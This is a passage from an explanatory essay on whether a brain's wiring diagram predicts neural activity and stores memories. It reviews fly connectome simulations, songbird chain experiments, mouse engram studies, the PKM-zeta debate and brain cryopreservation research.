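A hungry fly extends its proboscis, or feeding tube, when it tastes sugar. To test the model, Shiu and colleagues used it to predict which of 106 types of neuron in the feeding region would make the proboscis extend if activated, then activated each type with light in living flies. The model predicted that 11 types would make it extend, and 10 of them did. So did four of the 95 types that the model had ruled out. The model was therefore right about 95% of the time. Since most types don't make the proboscis extend, guessing "no" every time would have scored 87%, so a more informative result is that the model found 10 of the 14 types that do, with only one false positive.

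Shiu and colleagues also shuffled the connection strengths at random and left everything else unchanged. With the real connectome, simulated sugar activated the motor neuron that lifts the proboscis in every run, but with shuffled strengths it did so in only one run out of 100. This is strong evidence that the specific pattern of wiring produced the result, and that the neurons' individual electrical properties matter much less for this behaviour.

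The model wrongly predicted that flies could extend the proboscis without a cell type called Usnea. When the researchers disabled a gene that neurons need to process neuropeptides only in Usnea cells, the effect was the same as silencing the cells. Usnea therefore probably works through neuropeptides, a kind of chemical signal that the model leaves out.

The fly result may not contradict the worm result, because the two groups asked very different questions. Shiu and colleagues asked whether one motor neuron would fire at all, and they warned that their model's exact firing rates were unlikely to be right. Randi and colleagues compared the size of the response across thousands of pairs of neurons. Extending the proboscis towards sugar also resembles the escape responses that Faulkes described, since in both a short path leads from a known stimulus to a known movement. Wiring may predict this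 kind of behaviour well without helping much to predict what a fly does when nothing in particular is happening.

In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024), Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues instead estimated the missing electrical properties by training a model of the fly's motion-detecting pathways to detect motion in video clips. The model has 45,669 neurons of 64 types, and its wiring comes from connectomes. Training supplied values for the 734 numbers that the wiring left unknown, such as how quickly each type of neuron responds. The researchers did not use any recordings of neural activity to find these values.

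They trained 50 versions and compared the best ten with results from 26 earlier studies. Some visual neurons respond when light gets brighter and others when it gets darker. Biologists had established the preference of 32 cell types, and the typical prediction across the ten versions was correct for all of them. The models also identified the neurons known to respond to movement in one direction. Models with the real wiring but random values for the unknown numbers still predicted the light and dark preferences well, but not the direction preferences.

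Combining the wiring with a known task produced an impressive result, but it doesn't fully support the determination claim, because the training supplied information that the connectome lacks. The method also requires knowing what a circuit is for, which is reasonable for motion detection but hard to imagine for a whole human brain.

Seung himself predicted from wiring alone that six types of neuron in the fly's visual system help it to see shapes by encoding the orientation of what is in view (Seung, 2024, *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*). Recordings from living flies later confirmed the predicted function of the three types known as Dm3, according to a review by Kyllmann and Keesey (2026), *Connectomes*. The work has the same form as the memory test he proposed in 2010, but it concerns vision.

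### The whole fly in 2026

In October 2025, Berg, Beckett and colleagues released the wiring of a male fly's entire central nervous system, about 166,000 neurons (*Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*). This matters for prediction because the FlyWire map stops at the neck, cutting off the neurons that carry commands to the legs and wings.

Researchers are already running simulations on the new map. In *ApproxBrain*, Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of neurons that can still produce a given behaviour. They used an existing simulator of fly walking and a published circuit of 148 neurons. The circuit kept up its walking rhythm in all 32 tests, each with different randomly drawn simulator parameters, but it failed when any one of its three interneurons, which link its inputs to its motor neurons, was removed. If the determination claim is true, one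 would expect the rhythm to survive changes in the parameters, as it did at least within the range the researchers tried.

On the complete male nervous system, the input and motor neurons could not perform the task alone. Adding 93 other neurons succeeded only roughly, with a loss of up to 0.46 on a scale from 0 to 1. Mahdavi and colleagues stress that all their results describe a simulator, not an animal.

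In a September 2026 review, Kyllmann and Keesey call connectomes necessary but not sufficient for understanding how a nervous system works. They list many predictions from fly wiring that experiments later confirmed, including a pathway that opens the fly's breathing holes during flight. The list shows that wiring is very useful for generating hypotheses, but it doesn't show how often those hypotheses are wrong, because researchers are less likely to publish failed predictions. Kyllmann and Keesey also say that the same anatomy can support different computations, depending on neuromodulators, recent activity and what the animal is doing.

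The assessment has hardly changed since 2011, when *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* described wiring diagrams as probably necessary but perhaps not sufficient. Even "necessary" is debatable if the aim is only to predict activity. Randi and colleagues predicted the worm's spontaneous activity better from their recorded signals alone than from the connectome, though their approach requires a living animal.

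### Adding molecules to the map

*Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics* (Kording, Arkhipov, Shiu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to estimate what wiring maps lack, such as a synapse's strength or a neuron's electrical properties. Researchers would stimulate a piece of living tissue, measure how its neurons and synapses respond, and then image the same tissue in fine detail, including the kinds and positions of its molecules. With enough of these paired examples, a machine-learning system could learn to estimate the missing properties from images alone. Researchers could then apply it to tissue that nobody had recorded from and use the estimates in a simulation.

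In the equation, this would fill in the rest of W and most of E. It would not supply M, because a still image cannot show which neuromodulators were acting at a given moment. The system would instead estimate how the neurons would behave under each set of neuromodulators.

The data to train such a system do not exist yet, and Kording and colleagues acknowledge that the method could fail even with those data. The number of receptors at a synapse is not the same as its strength. Some relevant details may be impossible to label with current methods, or may disappear after death. Small errors in millions of synapses might add up. The method could also work for simple, repetitive circuits but fail in the mammalian cortex, where neurons vary much more. The group suggests starting with the retina, and says that failure there would end the programme.

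Success would show that a preserved structure can determine activity, but that structure would include many molecules as well as the wiring. The result would be closer to "You are your brain" and would not support the claim that you are your connectome.

### Passing states and lasting traits

Most of the evidence against the determination claim concerns changes that last for seconds, minutes or hours. A crab's stomach can chew at one moment and not the next, but the circuit controlling it stays the same and keeps its capacity for both rhythms. In Seung's terms, such changes affect a person's fast-changing self but not the stable one.

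So the failure to predict activity from wiring does not show that a person's lasting traits lie somewhere other than the wiring. Better evidence would be two animals with the same wiring whose behavior differed for life. The worms that feed alone and the worms that feed in groups come closest, although their wiring may also differ slightly. They inherit this difference in feeding rather than learn it, and none of these experiments tested where an animal stores what it learns.

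## Experiments on where memories are kept and whether they can be read

If the connections between neurons store memories, someone with only a map of an animal's wiring should be able to work out something the animal learned. In *Reading the Book of Memory* (2009), published the year before his talk, Seung explained how to try this with a songbird.

### Unscrambling a chain

A young male zebra finch learns a song by imitating an adult, and then repeats it almost identically. The core of the song, called the motif, lasts between half a second and a second. A brain area called HVC controls the song's timing. Some of its neurons send signals towards the vocal muscles, and each of these neurons fires a single burst during the motif, at the same moment every time to within a millisecond. According to the chain theory, each one excites the neurons that fire next.

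Suppose a chain has only five neurons, which the people tracing them have named P, Q, R, S and T in the order they happened to find them. They see four connections: P to T, Q to S, R to P, and T to Q. The neurons' locations don't help, because neurons that sit side by side in HVC don't fire one after the other. So a computer gives each neuron a position *t* on a line and adds up a penalty over all the connections:

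penalty = Σ (*t* of receiving neuron − *t* of sending neuron − 1)²

A connection has a penalty of zero if it runs exactly one step forward. In alphabetical order, with P at 1 and T at 5, the four connections have penalties of 9, 1, 9 and 16, a total of 35. In the order R, P, T, Q, S, all four penalties are zero. The neurons should therefore fire in that order when the bird sings, with R first and S last. If a recording from the same bird showed T firing before P, the prediction would be wrong.

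Real tissue is messier than this example, which a single stray connection from S back to P would ruin. P, T, Q and S would then form a loop, and the lowest penalty would put all four at the same position. Redundant connections along the chain help the method tolerate stray ones. Seung simulated 50 neurons, each connected to the next five, with a 1% chance of a stray connection between any other pair. After he scrambled them, the computer found an order good enough to make the chain visible again. It found no good order when he placed the same number of connections at random, so the method does not produce a chain from just any wiring. But it failed when stray connections became more common.

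Seung also pointed out that many weak synapses running backwards could obscure a chain of strong ones. The computer would then need the strengths of the synapses, which he hoped to estimate from their size.

He wrote that a successful prediction would amount to a kind of "mind-reading", which is a little generous. The order R, P, T, Q, S gives only the sequence in which the neurons fire, and if the theory is right, every zebra finch has such a chain. To work out what the bird sings, researchers would also have to trace the connections from HVC to the neurons that control the vocal muscles.

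The paper describes a similar test for a rat's memory of a place. Some neurons in the hippocampus, a brain region essential for many kinds of memory, fire only when the rat is at a particular spot. If neurons with neighbouring spots are more strongly connected, a computer could arrange them in two dimensions and predict where each one fires. In the model Seung used, the connections are random and never change, and learning alters only their strengths, so a list of which neurons connect would contain no memory.

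### The songbird test so far

When Seung proposed his test, there was already some evidence against the chain theory. Researchers who recorded from pairs of timing neurons had rarely found one connected to another. Kornfeld, Benezra and colleagues (2017), in *EM connectomics reveals axonal target variation in a sequence-generating network*, found a likely reason when they imaged a small block of HVC with an electron microscope. Close to the timing neurons' cell bodies, 115 of the 121 synapses they traced led to inhibitory neurons. On stretches of axon (a neuron's output branch) that probably lay farther away, 150 of 407 synapses led to other timing neurons. The earlier recordings probably missed these connections because they had mostly compared neurons that were close together.

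Kornfeld and colleagues estimated that each timing neuron makes about 190 synapses onto other timing neurons. That may be enough to form a chain, but the same number could equally connect the neurons in no particular order. The researchers had no recordings of when these neurons fired, and their block of tissue was too small for them to put the neurons in order. They wrote that a direct test would combine images of the neurons' activity with a reconstruction of as much as 500 million cubic microns of tissue, about 250 times the volume of their block.

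Later experiments made it more likely that HVC itself holds the sequence. Trusel, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Motor Control of Zebra Finch Song Syllable Sequences*, engineered finches whose HVC neurons respond to light. A brief flash during a song usually cut it off, and the bird often started again from the beginning. Birds could still sing the whole motif after the researchers had destroyed most or all of three areas that feed into HVC. Silencing a fourth, in the thalamus, made it harder to start a motif but didn't stop the bird from finishing one. The researchers also found that a second class of HVC neuron, which Seung had set aside, helps to produce the sequence, so a computer that ordered only the timing neurons might miss some of the links.

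The existing large songbird connectome covers Area X, which finches need for learning to sing, rather than HVC. *The songbird basal ganglia connectome* (Rother and colleagues, 2025) maps more than 8,500 neurons and about 20 million synapses there. In the public data on the SyConn website, HVC neurons appear only as incoming axons, so nobody can use that data to look for the chain.

Area X has been more useful for studying how a bird learns. *An anatomical substrate of credit assignment in reinforcement learning* (Kornfeld, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested a model in which the bird varies its song at random and strengthens whatever works. If the model is right, axons carrying the timing signal should end mainly on spines, the small knobs on a neuron's receiving branches, while axons carrying the random variation should tend to end on the branches themselves. In the larger of two samples,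 spines received 79% of the timing input, measured by synaptic area, but only 47% of the variation input. This is good support for the model, but the layout is probably the same in every finch, whatever it sings.

*Circuits of Birdsong*, from the Max Planck Institute of Neurobiology, describes linking an individual bird's song to its connectome as a long-term goal. The researchers say they do not yet clearly understand how wiring encodes learned behaviour, "even for the simplest behaviors".

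*Carboncopies Connect* (2025), the newsletter of the Carboncopies Foundation, a charity that promotes brain emulation, describes a $100,000 prize for the first person to decode a "non-trivial" memory from a static map of synapses. Nobody had won it by December 2025, and nobody appears to have published such a result by late 2026. The organisers have yet to settle what "non-trivial" means, and their definition will affect how hard the prize is to win. Someone might tell a trained animal from an untrained one just by counting enlarged synapses, but telling which of two songs a finch had learned would require reading the memory's content.

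### A fear memory under the electron microscope

Researchers have come closer to finding memories than to reading them. In *Synaptic architecture of a memory engram in the mouse hippocampus*, Uytiepo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave mice electric shocks in an unfamiliar box, which taught them to fear it. Thirty minutes later, a drug switched on a permanent label in neurons that had recently been active, and the label remained visible under an electron microscope. A week after training, the researchers reconstructed blocks of the hippocampus containing about 200,000 synapses each and compared labelled neurons with unlabelled ones.

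Labelled neurons showed no strong preference for connecting with each other, although a well-known theory of learning holds that neurons that fire together wire together. They had about as many spines and axon terminals as their neighbours, but their connections differed in form. Labelled axons had more multisynaptic boutons, swellings that each contact several receiving sites instead of one, and these boutons were more complex. The extra contacts went to both labelled and unlabelled neurons. Some individual synapses were also larger, and the mitochondria, which supply cells with energy, had changed.

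These results support the idea that learning changes the brain's wiring and the strength of its connections, but they don't fit the simplest version of that idea. In one part of the hippocampus, labelled neurons also needed more stimulation to fire, a change that a wiring map would miss.

Other groups have found different patterns. In 2018 Choi and colleagues in Seoul used fluorescent markers in the same pathway and found more and larger spines where neurons active during fear training connected to each other. Martinez-Serra, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Aging-independent decrease of complex multi-spine boutons in hippocampal area CA1*, reported that fear training reduced the number of complex boutons contacting several spines. Differences in timing and labelling may explain some of the variation, but researchers have not yet agreed on a visible signature of a memory.

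Even if researchers agreed on a signature of memory, it would not show what a mouse remembers. Uytiepo and colleagues used the label to choose which neurons to examine, and they already knew about the box and the shocks. They found average differences between groups of neurons, which would probably look much the same if the mice had learned to fear a different box. The label is also imprecise. It marked about 2.5% of neurons in untrained mice and about 9% in trained ones, so more than a quarter of the labelled neurons in trained mice may have had nothing to do with the training.

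### Memories without strengthened synapses

*Engram Cells Retain Memory Under Retrograde Amnesia* (Ryan, Roy and colleagues, 2015) reports an experiment that separated the role of connections between neurons from the role of those connections' strength. The researchers labelled neurons that were active while mice learned to fear a box, and made those neurons responsive to light. Straight after the training, they gave some of the mice a drug that blocks protein production. The next day these mice showed the usual signs of a lost memory: they had little fear of the box, and their labelled neurons lacked the stronger synapses and extra spines found in untreated mice. But when the researchers shone light on the labelled neurons, the mice froze in fear.

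The labelled neurons had also kept their preferential connections to labelled neurons in the next part of the hippocampus. Ryan and colleagues concluded that the pattern of connections may store a memory, while stronger synapses make it retrievable.

This is the best single result in favour of memories being kept in the wiring, rather than in the strengths of the connections. It is still a correlation, since the researchers did not remove the connections to see whether the memory would disappear. Something else inside the neurons could also have survived the drug. Freezing is a crude measure too, because it shows that the mouse is afraid but not how much it remembers about the box.

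How memories are stored may vary with age. In *Multi-input Synapses, but Not LTP-Strengthened Synapses, Correlate with Hippocampal Memory Storage*, Aziz, Kraev and colleagues (2019) found that memory in old mice correlated with spines that receive more than one input, which is a change in wiring. In young mice, the same laboratory found evidence for strengthened synapses instead.

### PKM-zeta and the molecular objection

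Most proteins at a synapse last only days or weeks, so something has to keep a synapse strong while its parts are replaced. Todd Sacktor, whose work Movshon cited against Seung in their debate, proposed that an enzyme called PKM-zeta does this. Most enzymes in its family need a signal to switch them on, but PKM-zeta stays active once a neuron has made it.

In 2006 Pastalkova, Sacktor and colleagues trained rats to avoid one part of a rotating platform. A day later they injected ZIP, a substance meant to block the molecule PKM-zeta, into the hippocampus, and the rats stopped avoiding that part. Another team then used ZIP to erase a taste aversion learned weeks earlier. It seemed that PKM-zeta alone might maintain long-term memories.

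Two groups undermined this in 2013 with mice bred to lack the gene for PKM-zeta. The mice learned and remembered normally. ZIP also still worked in them, although they had no PKM-zeta to block, so it must have been acting on something else.

Sacktor's group replied in 2016 that a related enzyme takes over in mice born without PKM-zeta. A strand of synthetic DNA that stops neurons from making PKM-zeta impaired memory in normal mice but not in the mutants, as expected if the mutants rely on a substitute. In 2024 the group reported that a second protein, KIBRA, holds PKM-zeta at strengthened synapses. Drugs that keep the two apart disrupted memories up to a month old in normal mice, but again not in the mutants. This is a good answer to the 2013 results, though most of the evidence comes from one group and its collaborators.

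Even if Sacktor is right, his theory undermines the storage claim less than Movshon suggested. PKM-zeta is the same molecule at every synapse, so memories would differ in which synapses it keeps strong. The theory therefore favours the view that memories are stored in the strengths of synapses. A map that records those strengths could include a memory without showing any PKM-zeta. But inferring strength from size would be unreliable if two synapses of the same size could differ greatly in strength because of their molecules.

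Other experiments challenge the storage claim more directly. In 2018 Bédécarrats, Glanzman and colleagues gave sea slugs repeated shocks, which made their defensive reflexes last longer. They then injected RNA from these slugs into untrained ones, whose reflexes also became longer. But the training had only made the slugs more reactive, and the RNA may simply have triggered a general change in the recipients' neurons. The result falls far short of showing that a molecule can encode a memory of a particular place or song.

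Johansson and colleagues (2014) make a stronger case for storage inside the cell. They trained individual neurons in the cerebellum of ferrets by stimulating their inputs directly, and the neurons learned to pause their firing after a delay that matched the training. The incoming signal had no timing pattern that could mark the right moment, so the researchers argued that the neuron itself stores the delay. If so, a wiring map would miss at least one simple kind of memory.

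### Memories in a silenced brain

All of this depends on memories being more than patterns of ongoing activity. Anna Bagenholm's recovery from the icy stream is evidence that they are, as are findings from surgery and animals. During some operations on the aorta, surgeons cool the patient to around 18 °C and stop the circulation, and scalp electrodes no longer detect brain activity. Patients can wake with their memories and personality, although some suffer brain damage.

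Scalp electrodes can't prove that every neuron is silent, but experiments on rats went further. In the 1950s Andjus and colleagues cooled trained rats to just above freezing, until their hearts and breathing stopped, and revived them about an hour later. The rats still remembered what they had learned about a maze. A memory that depended on continuous activity should not have survived this. But the cold could have preserved molecules as well as wiring, as in Bagenholm's case.

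At least one animal has kept a memory through much colder storage. Vita-More and Barranco (2015) taught young *C. elegans* worms to associate a smell with food, stored them in liquid nitrogen and revived them. As adults, the worms still responded to the smell. But a worm that small cools quickly and evenly, which a human brain cannot do.

### The frozen-brain test

Seung wanted someone to look for the connectome in a frozen brain, because both death and freezing could destroy it. When circulation stops, neurons run out of energy within minutes and begin to swell. Small blood vessels can become blocked, so protective chemicals pumped in later don't reach all the tissue. The damage is gradual, however. In 2019 Vrselja and colleagues restored some cell functions in pig brains four hours after slaughter, although they saw no sign of the coordinated activity associated with awareness.

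Freezing also damages the brain. Ice usually forms first between cells, which makes the remaining liquid saltier, and this liquid draws water out of the neurons. The crystals also push the tissue apart and tear membranes. Cryonics organisations try to avoid this through vitrification, which replaces much of the water with antifreeze chemicals so that the tissue turns glassy instead of crystallising. However, the chemicals can shrink the brain so much that its synapses are hard to make out.

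McIntyre and Fahy (2015), in *Aldehyde-Stabilized Cryopreservation*, avoided the shrinkage by first pumping glutaraldehyde, which locks proteins in place, through the blood vessels of rabbits and pigs. They then added antifreeze slowly and cooled the brains to −135 °C. Electron microscope images taken after rewarming showed well-preserved membranes and synapses. The work won the Brain Preservation Foundation's small mammal prize in 2016, when Seung was one of the judges, and its large mammal prize in 2018 for a pig brain.

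This comes close to the result Seung asked for, but under much better conditions than a typical cryonics patient gets. The researchers started with anaesthetised animals, so preservation began with hardly any delay. Glutaraldehyde preserves the brain's structure by making it chemically inert, which rules out revival by any known method. If such a brain still holds memories, someone would have to read them out or build a copy.

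In 2025 German and colleagues vitrified mouse brain tissue without fixing it. After rewarming, neurons in the hippocampus fired and their synapses could still strengthen, so the machinery for forming memories had survived. They did not test any memory that the mice already had. In 2026 the start-up Nectome reported good preservation of whole pig brains when fixation began minutes after the heart had stopped, using a procedure meant to be compatible with physician-assisted death. The same year, Fahy and colleagues examined small pieces of a human brain that the cryonics organisation Alcor had stored since 2014. They reported that much of the fine structure remained, but they did not trace a connectome.

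If a future team traced a brain's connectome and found every connection intact, that would rule out one way of losing the memories, but only someone who already accepted that connections store memories could conclude that they were still there. An image also shows only what the stain and the microscope can pick up, and a synapse may look normal after losing the molecules that set its strength.

A more convincing test would combine the frozen brain with Seung's birdsong experiment. Researchers could teach each animal one of two things, preserve the brains, and ask colleagues to work out from the tissue alone which animal had learned which. If the colleagues succeeded, the memory must have survived in a readable form. Nobody has done this with any preserved brain. Even success with a human brain would not settle whether the person had survived or had only left a very detailed record.
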